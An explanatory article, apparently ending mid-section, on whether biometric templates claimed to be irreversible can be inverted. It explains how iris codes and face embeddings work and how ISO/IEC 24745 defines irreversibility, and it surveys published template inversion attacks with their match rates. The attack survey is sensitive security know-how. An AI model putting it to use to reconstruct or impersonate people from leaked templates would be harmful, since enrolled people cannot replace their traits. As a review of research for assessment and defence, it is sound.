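# Can machine learning reverse biometric templates that are said to be irreversible?

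## Biometric templates and the claim that they cannot be reversed

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people by physical or behavioural traits, such as the face, iris, fingerprint or voice. A biometric system first enrols a person by scanning the trait and storing a reference, then compares later scans with that reference. Most systems store the reference as a template, a string of numbers that software computes from the image, rather than as a photograph. Vendors often say that nobody can turn those numbers back into the image. The biometrics company IDEMIA, in *Biometric Template Storage and Privacy*, calls it "technically impossible" to reverse-engineer its template to the original.

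It matters whether such assurances hold, because a person cannot replace the trait behind a leaked template. People can change a leaked password, but ISO (2022) points out in ISO/IEC 24745, its standard on protecting biometric information, that they generally cannot do the same with biometrics. At most, a person can enrol another finger or the other eye, and there is no such substitute for a face.

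The stakes are especially high for proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a real human who has signed up only once. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie et al., 2024) gives as its main example World ID, the identity system of the Worldcoin project, which scans people's irises. It also cites Red Cross aid distribution, where everyone may apply but nobody should collect twice. Both enforce the limit with a biometric database. That database must cover every participant, so a single leak could expose traits that none of them can change.

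### From a scan to a template

*Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026), a study of systems that compare encrypted templates, divides enrolment into three steps. The system cleans up the raw sample, extracts features from it to form the template, and protects the template before storing it. Most of the dispute over irreversibility concerns unprotected templates, which a system stores if it skips the last step.

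For a face, cleaning up means finding the face in the photograph, cropping it and turning it upright. A neural network then computes an embedding, a list of usually a few hundred real numbers. Training has adjusted the network until two photographs of one person give nearby lists and photographs of different people give distant ones. Otroshi Shahreza (2024), in a thesis on attacks against face recognition, describes the rest of the process: the system stores the features in its database, extracts new ones at each recognition and compares the two. The usual measure of likeness is the cosine similarity,

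cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of the lists makes the result depend only on their directions. For example, with lists of two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, whereas (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. The system declares a match when the similarity exceeds a threshold chosen by its operator.

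Iris codes come from fixed filters instead, an approach that John Daugman of Cambridge University originated. The software first locates the iris in a photograph of the eye. *Lowering the Barrier to IREX Participation* (Khan, Flynn and Czajka, 2026) describes how World's open-source software does this with a neural network that has two outputs. One marks the pupil, the iris and the white of the eye, and the other marks eyelashes and anything else that covers the iris texture. The software then unrolls the ring of the iris into a rectangle, with one axis running round the ring and the other outward from the pupil. According to the University of Cambridge's *Mathematical Explanation of Iris Recognition*, these coordinates cancel out the effects of the distance between eye and camera and of the pupil widening.

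Next the software filters the rectangle with Gabor wavelets, which are small patches of wave that fade out at the edges. Each wavelet, laid over one spot, produces a number with two components, which can be drawn as an arrow. The arrow's length, or amplitude, measures how strongly the texture resembles the wave at that spot. Its angle, or phase, records where the light and dark bands fall. *Iris Image Reconstruction from Binary Templates* (Galbally, Ross and colleagues, 2013) explains that iris software discards the length because it varies with contrast, illumination and camera gain. The software keeps only the quarter of the circle in which the arrow lies, and writes it as two bits, which are 11, 01, 00 or 10 in order around the circle. *An Analysis of IrisCode* notes that, with this order, an arrow drifting into the neighbouring quarter changes only one bit. Daugman's version has 1,024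 such pairs, for a code of 2,048 bits, according to *Statistically Secure Identities*, an explainer from the British Institute of Mathematics and its Applications (IMA). World ID uses 12,800 bits.

Eyelids, lashes and reflections often hide part of an iris, so the software also writes a mask, a second string of the same length with a 1 for each usable bit and a 0 for each unusable one.

Some newer iris software drops the fixed filters. In TripletIris and ArcIris, two matchers from Khan and colleagues, a neural network computes the template, so an iris system may store an embedding much as a face system does.

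### Comparing two iris codes

Two iris codes match when few of their bits differ. The masked Hamming distance is the share of differing bits among the positions that are usable in both codes. For codes A and B with masks P and Q,

HD = ones((A ⊕ B) ∧ P ∧ Q) / ones(P ∧ Q)

Here ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 where two bits differ, ∧ ("and") gives 1 where both bits are 1, and ones( ) counts the 1s. Identical codes have a distance of 0. Codes from two different eyes have a distance of about 0.5, because each pair of compared bits is equally likely to match or differ.

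The University of Cambridge's *Quick Primer* on iris recognition compares two eight-bit codes, 11000100 and 11011100. Suppose also that an eyelash covers the fifth position in the first scan and a reflection spoils the eighth position in the second.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
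| Differ? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mask Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Usable in both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Usable and different | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without masks, the distance would be 2/8 = 0.25. The masks rule out positions 5 and 8, which leaves six usable positions and one difference, so HD = 1/6, or about 0.17. Eight bits are far too few to identify anyone. If each of the six usable bits had an even chance of disagreeing, a stranger's code would differ in at most one of them in 7 cases out of 64, so about one stranger in nine would score as well as this. Real codes distinguish people better because they are longer. According to Daugman (2023), *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, software comparing 2,048-bit codes can tolerate disagreement in 30% of the bits and still expect less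 than one false match in a billion comparisons.

People tilt their heads, and each eye can rotate in its socket by almost 15 degrees, so a second scan of the same eye may give the same bits in shifted positions. The software therefore compares the two codes at a range of offsets. Bloemen and colleagues report that World ID tries 31 rotations for each eye, or 62 passes through the database per sign-up. With ten million stored codes, that is 620 million comparisons.

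### Error rates and deduplication

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between scans of the same person that it wrongly rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so testers fix one and report the other. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires fingerprint matchers for federal identity cards to reach an FNMR of at most 1% at an FMR of 1%, using two fingers.

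For iris codes, lowering the FMR raises the FNMR unusually little. Daugman compares his predictions with results from NIST iris trials of up to 1.2 trillion comparisons. When the threshold allowed 33% of the bits to disagree, NIST measured one false match in 3.4 million comparisons, and at 30% it was one in 2 billion. Daugman notes that operators can cut the FMR by a factor of 10,000 or more before the FNMR doubles.

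How low the FMR needs to be depends on the task. In verification, a person claims an identity and the system makes one comparison, with the reference stored under that name. An FMR of one in a thousand may be quite acceptable there. Deduplication means comparing each new person's template with all the enrolled ones, to stop anyone from enrolling twice. Over the life of the database this amounts to comparing everyone with everyone, and N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The chance that no pair produces a false match is

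(1 − FMR)^(N(N − 1)/2)

Daugman calls this the biometric birthday problem, after the puzzle of how many people must gather before two of them probably share a birthday. At an FMR of one in a thousand, which he takes as a good benchmark for face recognition, 38 people form 703 pairs, and the chance of no false match is 0.495. For small rates, a false match becomes more likely than not at approximately √(1.386/FMR) people.

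| False match rate | People enrolled when a false match becomes likelier than not |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 38 |
| 1 in a million | 1,177 |
| 1 in a billion | 37,229 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1.2 million |
| 1 in 10^18 | 1.2 billion |

India enrolled 1.4 billion people in Aadhaar, its national identity programme, and compared each new person with everyone already enrolled. Daugman calculates that a match on both eyes, with at most 29% of the bits disagreeing in each, would have a false match rate of about one in 10^20, which is low enough for a population of 12 billion. He has an interest in the method because he invented it, but NIST's measurements agree closely with his predictions for one eye.

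Deduplication also constrains what the operator must store. For verification, the template can stay on the user's phone, and Biometric Update, a trade publication, describes storage in the phone's secure chip. This cannot stop a person from enrolling twice, because someone who wants a second account will not present the first template. The operator therefore needs a record of every enrolled person that it can compare with each new scan for as long as the system runs. The record must also tolerate noise, because two scans of one eye never agree in every bit. This rules out the cryptographic hashes that websites use for passwords, since a hash changes completely when a single bit does.

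### What "irreversible" can mean

A vendor who calls a template irreversible may mean any of three things, and people often treat evidence for one as if it proved the others.

The narrowest claim is that nobody can recover the exact image, which is largely true for iris codes. An iris code discards the amplitudes and keeps the phase only to the nearest quarter-turn, so a great many different images would produce the same code. IDEMIA's wording refers to "the original image", so it covers only this claim.

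A stronger claim is that nobody can produce any image that matches the template. An impostor does not need the original photograph, only an image that the software accepts, and that image may look wrong to a person. In *Researchers target iris templates* (2012), a SecureIDNews report on work by Galbally and colleagues, one of the researchers, Arun Ross, said that a human expert would immediately recognise the recreated irises as different. Commercial matching software nonetheless accepted many of them. Joseph Pritikin of AOptix Technologies, which made iris scanners, objected that the team had never used a real scanner, with its encryption and its checks against fakes. His objection is fair for attempts to fool a scanner, but it does not support the claim that nobody can compute a matching image from the template.

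The third claim, that nobody can tie the record to a person, can fail without any reconstruction. Whoever holds an unprotected template and the software that made it can compute a new template from a scan of a known person and compare the two. For a face embedding, a photograph from a social network may be enough. Deduplication makes the same comparison at every sign-up, so an unprotected template cannot prevent it and still be usable for deduplication. Public photographs may mean that a reconstructed face reveals little, but they also make it possible to find out who enrolled from a list of templates without names.

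### How the early belief gave way

Around 2000 the industry rarely drew these distinctions. Adler (2003) reported that vendors uniformly called it impossible or infeasible to recreate an image from a template, and that people therefore treated templates as non-identifiable data, much like a password hash. The reasons he listed were that a template records features, such as the points where fingerprint ridges end, rather than pixels; uses only a small portion of the image; takes up a few hundred bytes; and has a proprietary format. Small size and selective features are good reasons to doubt that anyone could recover the exact image, but they don't rule out building a different image that matches. A proprietary format protects templates only until someone works out the format.

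In a 2001 bachelor's thesis at the Australian National University, Hill worked out the file format of one unnamed product's stored fingerprint templates and wrote software that generated images from them. The images scored highly against the originals and showed their essential characteristics. Adler summarises a later report by the International Biometric Group, a consultancy, which rated producing an image that fools the algorithm as achievable, a rough likeness as very likely achievable, and a virtually identical image as very difficult, "though perhaps not impossible".

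Two years later Bromba considered the question in general terms. *Reversing the Irreversible*, a survey of the field by Gomez-Barrero and Galbally (2024), reports Bromba's three conclusions. First, some templates are by definition so similar to the raw data that the two are barely distinguishable. Second, the raw data can often be reconstructed well enough for misuse, meaning that the system accepts the result. Third, even where reconstruction is impossible, people can still misuse the template. The second conclusion contradicts the claim that no matching image exists, and the third allows for harms that need no image, such as tying a record to a person.

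The belief that biometric templates cannot be reversed lasted longest for irises. Galbally and colleagues (2013) described it as common in the field, and *Adversarial Examples to Fool Iris Recognition Systems* (Soleymani, Dabouei and colleagues, 2019) still called generating an iris image from its code "theoretically" impossible. In June 2025, Gomez-Barrero described the belief in the past tense in a security conference presentation, *Impersonation Attacks on Biometric Systems*.

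### What ISO/IEC 24745 requires

ISO and the IEC made irreversibility a formal requirement in their standard ISO/IEC 24745. The current edition dates from February 2022, and ISO lists "more explicit enforcement of irreversibility and unlinkability" among its changes from the 2011 edition.

Under the standard, a transform is irreversible if someone who knows its output cannot determine "any information" about the biometric data that went into it. Unlinkability means that nobody can link two or more references to each other or to the people they came from. Renewability means that an operator can derive many unlinkable references from one person, each of which can be used to recognise that person without revealing anything about the original biometric data. Revocability is the ability to stop a particular reference from verifying successfully in future. An operator replacing a leaked record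 needs both renewability and revocability, since revoking the old record is of little use if the new one is the same.

These definitions are stricter than most sales material. The input to the transform may be an image or features that software has already extracted from one. On that reading, an embedding or a plain iris code itself needs protection, and computing it from a photograph does not meet the requirement. Encryption does not automatically meet it either, because ISO does not count an encrypted record as a protected identifier if the cipher lets a system decrypt it before comparison. Biometric Update's assurance that properly encrypted templates are "practically impossible" to turn back into images therefore depends mainly on who holds the key.

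Read literally, "any information" may be a stricter standard than a deduplication system can meet, because a record that can be used to check whether a new scan belongs to the same person reveals something to whoever can run the check. Designers can limit who is able to run it, as World ID does by splitting iris codes among several parties, and data protection authorities apply their own legal tests. Unprotected templates most clearly fail the renewability requirement. The same software gives nearly the same code each time it is applied to the same eye, which is why recognition works, so a person who enrolled again after a leak would produce much the same record that the thief already had.

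## Why a template that discards information can still be inverted, and how success is measured

A template's small size, one of the vendors' early reasons for calling it irreversible, only stops an attacker from recovering the exact image. Counting the possible images shows how many others the attacker could use instead.

### Many images share one code

Czajka and Bowyer (2018), in *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition*, count the possibilities. A standard iris image has 640 × 480 pixels, each with one of 256 grey levels, which take 8 bits to write down. The whole image takes 640 × 480 × 8 = 2,457,600 bits, so there are 2^2,457,600 possible images. A typical iris code has 2,048 bits, so there are only 2^2,048 possible codes. The average number of images per code is

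2^2,457,600 / 2^2,048 = 2^2,455,552

Someone who has only the code cannot tell which of these images the camera took, so they cannot recover the original with certainty. But an attacker who only wants the software to accept an image can use any of them, or an image with a slightly different code. If the software tolerates disagreement in 30% of the bits, about 2^1,800 different codes match any one code.

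Discarding information therefore helps this attacker. If the designers shortened the code by one bit, twice as many images would map to each code on average. The same reasoning applies to faces, though the difference in size between image and template is smaller. In *LBFTI*, Shen, Gan and Xia (2026) reconstruct colour images of 128 × 128 pixels from embeddings of 512 numbers. At 32 bits per number, the embedding takes 16,384 bits, and the image takes 24 times as many.

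Most of the images counted look like static, and Czajka and Bowyer note that a matching image may not look like an iris. The count also shows only that matching images exist, but not that anyone can find them. The cryptographic hash SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, so a vast number of files share each output, yet nobody knows a practical way to find a file that gives a chosen output. Inverting templates is practical because of how they respond to small changes in the image.

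### Why a template cannot behave like a hash

Changing a single bit of a hash's input changes the output completely, so an almost correct guess gives an output no closer to the target than a random guess does. An attacker can therefore only try inputs one by one.

Recognition requires templates from two scans of one person to be close together, and that closeness gives an attacker a signal to follow. If a lock with a four-digit code only opens or stays shut, a thief may have to try all 10,000 combinations. If the lock also showed how many digits were right, the thief could work out one digit at a time, in at most ten tries each, or 40 in all. A similarity score similarly shows whether a change to a trial image improved the match, so an attacker can keep the changes that help. Czajka and Bowyer describe a search of this kind by Rathgeb and Uhl, which in the best case reached a match after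 about 1,400 passes over an artificial iris image.

The images that fit a given iris code also have a regular structure, unlike those that fit a hash output. Each pair of bits in the code records which quarter of the circle a filter's response, drawn as an arrow, points into. Raising an image's contrast lengthens its arrows without turning them, so the code stays the same. Averaging two images averages their arrows, and the average of two arrows in the same quarter also lies in that quarter. An average of two images that fit a code therefore fits it too. Mathematicians call a set with these properties a convex cone. *Modeling IrisCode and its Variants as Convex Polyhedral Cones* bases a security analysis on this structure and warns against assuming, without thorough study, that such templates are secure.

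### What a generative model adds

A search over all possible images can easily end at one that matches the template but looks like noise. Generative models avoid much of this because they have learned from many real images what a face or an iris looks like. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. One produces images, and the other learns to tell them from real photographs. After training, the first network turns almost any list of numbers into a plausible face. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, then makes new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps.

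An attacker with either kind of model searches only plausible faces and uses the template to choose among them. The model has already learned what faces have in common, such as the layout of the features and the texture of skin. If the template holds no information about a detail, such as the hair or the background, the model fills in something likely, which may be wrong.

Results in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) indicate how much this knowledge contributes. The paper studies a related kind of attack, which reconstructs the faces a classifier was trained on rather than the face behind a stored template. One attack showed the right person in 34.5% of its images when its generator had been trained on photographs of faces, but in only 1.6% when the generator had been trained on MetFaces, a collection of faces from artworks. Gemini 2.0, a model that takes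 both images and text, judged whether each image showed the right person. On pairs of real photographs, it had recognised 94% of those showing the same person and rejected 96% of those showing different people.

However, prior knowledge cannot supply the identity itself. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) ran four inversion methods on embeddings from several networks. A separate face recognition system accepted 67% to 100% of the reconstructions from face recognition embeddings, depending on the method. For networks trained on images in general, such as CLIP and DINOv2, the rate was at or near zero. In this comparison, the embeddings that resisted inversion were also poor at telling people apart. A simple matcher trained on the embeddings, set to allow about one false match in 10,000, recognised 94% of same-person pairs using ArcFace, a face recognition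 network, but only 6% to 20% using the general networks. George and colleagues caution that the outcome depends on the generative model and the computing budget, so a failed inversion does not prove that an embedding is private.

### What the attacker needs to know

An attacker needs a template, which Gomez-Barrero and Galbally's survey notes could come from a leaked central database, interception during a comparison, a smartcard, or even an unencrypted barcode on a plastic card. The attacker also needs some knowledge of the system that made the template. The survey sorts published attacks into four levels by how much knowledge they require, and treats those that require less as the greater threat because that knowledge is easier to get.

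| Knowledge required | What the attacker has | Traits in the survey's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Template format | The layout and meaning of the stored numbers | Fingerprint |
| Similarity scores | A score for each trial image against the template | Face, iris, hand shape |
| Scores and comparison function | Also the formula that turns two templates into a score | Face |
| Feature extraction | The method that computes a template from an image | Face, iris, handwriting |

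Some of the knowledge an attacker needs may be public. International standards define a common format for fingerprint templates so that different systems can exchange them, and attackers can read those standards. Most iris software follows Daugman's approach, and open-source versions exist, so an attacker can compute comparison scores without access to the system under attack.

Operators can try to withhold the scores. The BioAPI Consortium, which wrote a common programming interface for biometric software, recommends reporting them only in coarse steps, so that small improvements do not show. Gomez-Barrero and Galbally note that this blocks many searches but not all, and reduces recognition accuracy somewhat. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* examines attacks that use only the system's accept or reject decisions. Coarse scores also give no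 protection if a thief has a leaked, unprotected template and can compute exact scores with a copy of the software.

Some recent attacks on face templates do not fit the four levels well. Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit any photograph to the recognition network and receive its embedding, but does not know how the network works internally. This attacker gets more than a score, but knows less than an attacker at the survey's top level. The assumption may be realistic wherever an operator uses a network that others can download or buy.

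### The inversion attack match rate

The inversion attack match rate (IAMR) is the share of attacked people for whom the system accepts a reconstruction. Gomez-Barrero and Galbally define it as

IAMR = (1/M) × Σ [ max(S₁, …, S_N) > δ ]

M is the number of people under attack, and N is the number of images the attacker reconstructs for each person. The S values are one person's similarity scores, and δ is the system's threshold. The bracket equals 1 if the person's best score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, because the attacker needs only one success. The sum runs over all M people.

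For example, suppose an attacker makes three images for each of five people, with these invented scores:

| Person | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| E | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

At a threshold of 0.40, the best scores of A, B, D and E pass, so the IAMR is 4/5, or 80%. If the attacker had made only the first image for each person, only A and D would pass and the IAMR would be 40%. At a stricter threshold of 0.60, only A passes, even with three images per person, so the IAMR is 20%.

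An IAMR therefore means little unless the study also gives the number of images and the false match rate (FMR) that the threshold produces. The survey lists FMRs of 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01% as usual test points for low, medium and high security. The FMR is also the baseline, because a stranger's photograph would pass at that rate. If the FMR is 0.1% and the attacker uses one image per person, an IAMR of 0.1% would mean the attacker gained nothing from the template, while an IAMR of 90% would be 900 times the baseline.

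### Same or different sample, same or different system

The result also depends on how the tester checks the reconstruction. The tester may compare it with a reference from the scan that produced the leaked template or from another scan of the same person, using either the software that made the template or different software. Gomez-Barrero and Galbally combine these choices into four scenarios, which they rank from lowest to highest risk.

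| Scenario | Scan behind the reference | Recognition software | What a high IAMR shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same as the leaked template | Same | The template yields an image that its own software accepts |
| 2 | Another scan of the person | Same | A leak from one service threatens others that use the same software |
| 3 | Same as the leaked template | Different | The match does not depend on the quirks of one program |
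| 4 | Another scan of the person | Different | A leak threatens services with their own scans and software |

A high IAMR in scenario 1 refutes a vendor who says that nobody can produce a matching image. This scenario is the mildest security threat, because the attacker needs the record that the target system stores. Scenario 4 comes closest to the harm that makes biometric leaks hard to repair. If two aid agencies scan the same people with different equipment, a leak at one could let an attacker impersonate those people at the other. According to Biometric Update's *Spanish data protection regulator targets 14 misconceptions about biometrics in technical note*, Spain's data protection authority warns that even partial reconstructions may be enough to fool other biometric systems.

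The choice of scenario can greatly change the result. Shen and colleagues tested their reconstructions on AgeDB, which contains photographs of famous people at different ages, using one face recognition network throughout and an FMR of 0.1%. The network accepted 99.1% of the reconstructions when it compared them with the original photograph (scenario 1), but only 33.0% when it compared them with other photographs of the same person (scenario 2). Some of that drop is unrelated to inversion, because genuine photographs taken years apart also match less often. In the survey's iris example, the success rate fell only from 100% in scenario 1 to 90.9% in scenario 4, at an FMR of 0.01% and with five images per template.

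In all four scenarios the image goes straight to the recognition software, so IAMR does not measure whether an attacker could get a fake past a scanner's camera and its checks.

### Why a match may not look like the person

Security depends on whether the software accepts the image. Privacy also depends on what a person would learn from the image, which IAMR does not measure. Optimizing an image for a high score may produce patterns, called adversarial features, that raise the score without making the face more like its owner's.

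Testing on other software, as in scenarios 3 and 4, is the usual safeguard. *DiffMI* (2025) argues that such features exploit the weaknesses of one particular network, so a match on networks not used in the attack demonstrates a true privacy breach. Findings by Ho and colleagues suggest that this conclusion is too strong. They gave reconstructions that did not show the right person to a second network, trained on the same photographs of the same people. It accepted 89% of them as the target, against 0.9% of ordinary photographs of strangers, so the misleading features had carried over from one network to the other. Scenario 3 is still better evidence than scenario 1, because two commercial face recognition systems may have less in common than these two networks. The evidence is stronger the more the second system differs from the first.

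Ho and colleagues also compared the standard automatic test with human judgement. The test passed 43.7% of the reconstructions that people said did not show the target. Across 27 combinations of attack, network and training data, some attacks scored over 90% on the automatic test, but none reached 80% when Gemini judged the reconstructions. These figures come from attacks on classifiers, so the error rate for stored templates may differ.

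People recognise many reconstructions. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) reconstructs training images from models that handle images and text. In tests on two sets of faces and one of dog breeds, human annotators accepted 53% to 61% of the results as showing the right identity. Shen and colleagues tested reconstructions from stored face templates with an online questionnaire in which people saw a reconstruction and chose the original from four photographs. The 156 valid respondents were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

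That figure probably overstates how well a stranger could identify someone from a reconstruction. The three wrong photographs were chosen at random from a public collection, so in many questions sex, age or hair colour may have been enough to rule them out. A harder test would use wrong answers that resemble the target, or ask people who know the target to name the face without any options.

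## Reconstructing faces from face recognition templates

Researchers have published attacks on the templates of neural face recognition networks since at least 2016. Most of the later attacks target ArcFace, a network whose templates are lists of 512 numbers, and use the same few photograph collections, so their results can be roughly compared. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, gathered from the internet. AgeDB has 16,488 photographs of 568 famous people and is harder because two pictures of one person may be decades apart. MOBIO has pictures of 150 people from mobile devices. The rates below are inversion attack match rates (IAMR) at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% unless another threshold is given.

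### From low-resolution decoders to ready-made generators

The first attacks trained a neural network, called a decoder, to turn a template directly into an image. Zhmoginov and Sandler's 2016 attack required full knowledge of the recognition network. In 2018, Mai and colleagues trained a decoder without seeing inside the network, using only photographs they submitted to it and the templates it returned. Their decoder produced small, low-resolution faces.

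Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023), in *Face Reconstruction from Facial Templates by Learning Latent Space of a Generator*, ran Mai's decoder on ArcFace templates of LFW photographs. The better of two versions produced a match 40.3% of the time. That is about 400 times the rate at which strangers' photographs match, but far below the 96.4% that ArcFace reaches when it compares two real photographs of one person. Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024), in *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, tested the same design again and measured 61.7%. Both tests came from Idiap, a Swiss research institute, yet they differed by 21 points, so a gap of a few points between papers is weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

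Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel built their own attack on StyleGAN3, a GAN that already produces realistic faces at high resolution, and trained only a small network to translate a template into the GAN's internal description of a face. An attacker who knew ArcFace completely had a success rate of 86.8% on LFW and 92.4% on MOBIO. An attacker who could only submit photographs to ArcFace, and who used a different recognition network as a stand-in, still reached 77.2% on LFW, so keeping the network's internals secret lowered the success rate by less than ten points. For templates from a second network, ElasticFace, secrecy did not lower the rate, which was 82.5% with full knowledge and 83.4% without.

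In *Template Inversion Attack against Face Recognition Systems using 3D Face Reconstruction*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel then reconstructed a three-dimensional head, which an attacker can turn to find the angle that scores best. When the attacker had full knowledge of ArcFace, the front view matched 79.8% of the time on LFW and the best angle 84.3%. Without that knowledge, the rates were 51.8% and 61.6%. The 3D attack passed the software's check less often than the flat one, and later work has outperformed both.

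### Foundation models and transfer to other systems

Arc2Face, which appeared in 2024, generates a particular person's face from an embedding, whereas StyleGAN3 learned what faces look like in general. Arc2Face is a foundation model, meaning a large model that others can adapt to new tasks, and its developers trained it on 42 million photographs. It works with the embeddings of only one recognition network, so Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues added a small component that converts other networks' embeddings into the form it accepts. They assume that the attacker has a leaked template and can submit photographs to the network that made it, but has no access to the network's internals.

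The Arc2Face attack reached 95.7% on LFW, 86.4% on AgeDB and 100% on MOBIO. It also needed much less computing than the 3D attack. Training its added component took seconds on one graphics card, whereas each model for the 3D attack had taken about a month. Arc2Face is a diffusion model, and such models had been slow at this task. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's *Comprehensive Vulnerability Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems to Template Inversion Attacks* describes an earlier diffusion attack that needed four minutes to produce an image of 64 × 64 pixels. The Arc2Face attack produces a larger image in a fraction of a second.

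The bigger change was in transfer, how often a system other than the one that leaked the template accepts the reconstruction. The table covers ArcFace templates from LFW, with an attacker who cannot see inside ArcFace. Its first column of figures shows how often each network accepts two real photographs of one person as a match at the same threshold.

| Network judging the image | Real photographs | Mai's decoder (2018) | StyleGAN3 attack (2023) | Arc2Face attack (2024) |
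|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (made the template) | 96.4% | 40.3% | 77.2% | 95.7% |
| ElasticFace | 94.7% | 34.4% | 68.1% | 92.4% |
| Swin | 87.8% | 23.9% | 48.3% | 86.7% |
| HRNet | 78.4% | 7.8% | 28.5% | 76.2% |
| AttentionNet | 72.8% | 7.2% | 28.9% | 73.4% |

The 2023 attack used ElasticFace as its stand-in network during training, so only the last three rows test it on systems it wasn't trained with. In those rows, its reconstructions passed between a third and just over half as often as real photographs. A year later the gap had almost closed, and AttentionNet accepted reconstructions slightly more often than real photographs. This can happen because the researchers treat the leaked template as the enrolled one, so a reconstruction is probably compared with a reference from the same photograph it came from, whereas a real pair consists of two different photographs. The gap was wider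 on AgeDB, where five other networks accepted 67.8% to 80.9% of reconstructions and 93.9% to 97.6% of real pairs.

In the table, poor recognition networks also accept fewer reconstructions. The Idiap researchers repeatedly observe that more accurate networks are more vulnerable. This is partly because a network that rejects a quarter of real photographs will also reject many good reconstructions. Even so, upgrading to better recognition software does not make an operator's system safer, and may make it less safe.

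DiffMI, a 2025 attack, reduces the work required in a different way. George and colleagues describe it as needing no training of its own because it starts from an existing diffusion model of faces. However, the attacker must have complete knowledge of the recognition network.

### One photograph or another

Two attacks from 2026 try to reconstruct faces that look right to people and also match in face recognition software. CLIP-FTI uses CLIP, a model that links images to text, to add information about visible attributes to a StyleGAN3 attack. LBFTI, by Shen and colleagues, draws the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth separately, then the skin, then everything else, and joins the layers into one face.

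Shen and colleagues tested both, along with the 2023 StyleGAN3 attack, on ArcFace templates. They compared each reconstruction first with the photograph used to make the template and then with other photographs of the same person.

| Attack | LFW, same photograph | LFW, another photograph | AgeDB, another photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 attack (2023) | 99.8% | 69.8% | 23.9% |
| CLIP-FTI (2026) | 99.2% | 62.8% | 21.0% |
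| LBFTI (2026) | 99.9% | 95.1% | 33.0% |

All three attacks are close to perfect on the easier test, so it can no longer show which is best. The success rate also depends heavily on the set-up. The 2023 attack reaches 86.8% in the paper that introduced it, but 99.8% or 69.8% here, depending on the test, with the same photographs and the same FMR.

LBFTI's lead on other photographs looks large, and it held on software the attack had not used. ElasticFace accepted 94.1% of its reconstructions from ArcFace templates, against 35.4% to 62.8% for the rival attacks. However, the comparison left out DSCasConv, a 2024 decoder for which the same team, in another 2026 paper, measured 98.4% on LFW with another photograph of the person. On software matching alone, LBFTI was not an advance. Shen and colleagues argue that older reconstructions pass the software but get the features wrong, and 85% of participants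 in their questionnaire judged LBFTI's images closer to the originals than the other attacks' images were.

Attacks improved less in harder tests. Four attacks published between 2023 and 2026 all succeeded 13.2% to 13.5% of the time on ElasticFace templates from AgeDB when the reconstruction was compared with a different photograph of the same person. This is over 130 times the rate at which strangers match, but three years of work on generators had not raised it. A template is made from one photograph, taken at one age, so a better generator cannot add what the person looked like thirty years earlier.

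### Templates from an unknown network

All the attacks so far assume that the attacker knows which network made the template and can at least submit photographs to it. Someone who steals a database from a company with its own private software may have neither advantage. In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection this gives. They trained four earlier attacks on ArcFace templates and tested them on templates from six other recognition networks. Even with the original photograph as the reference, the match rates fell to between 0.04% and 0.19%, about the same as for strangers' photographs at an FMR of 0.1%.

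Their own attack tries to work without that knowledge. They sorted 19 recognition networks published since 2015 into five families by how their training arranges templates in space. ArcFace, for example, uses only the direction of the template vector and ignores its length, whereas MagFace and AdaFace produce longer vectors for clearer photographs. For each family, the attack trains a specialist network on one example. Another network estimates which family a new template resembles and weights the specialists' contributions accordingly.

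| Source of the template | Same photograph | Another photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Five networks used in training | 88.2% to 99.2% | 41.5% to 57.2% |
| Six networks absent from training | 24.7% to 36.6% | 14.6% to 16.8% |
| Earlier attacks on those six networks | 0.04% to 0.19% | at most 0.9% |

The reconstruction of a template from an unfamiliar network therefore succeeds in roughly one case in three. This weakens the old argument that a proprietary format keeps templates safe, though it still gives some protection. ElasticFace belongs to the same family as ArcFace, yet the success rate for its templates was only 36.4%, so the similarity between the two networks helped the attack only in part. A thief without the software also cannot compute a score to find out which reconstructions are good. The new attack's generality reduced its accuracy on ArcFace templates, where its reconstructions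 matched another photograph 57.2% of the time, compared with 98.4% for the specialised DSCasConv.

### A fifth of a template

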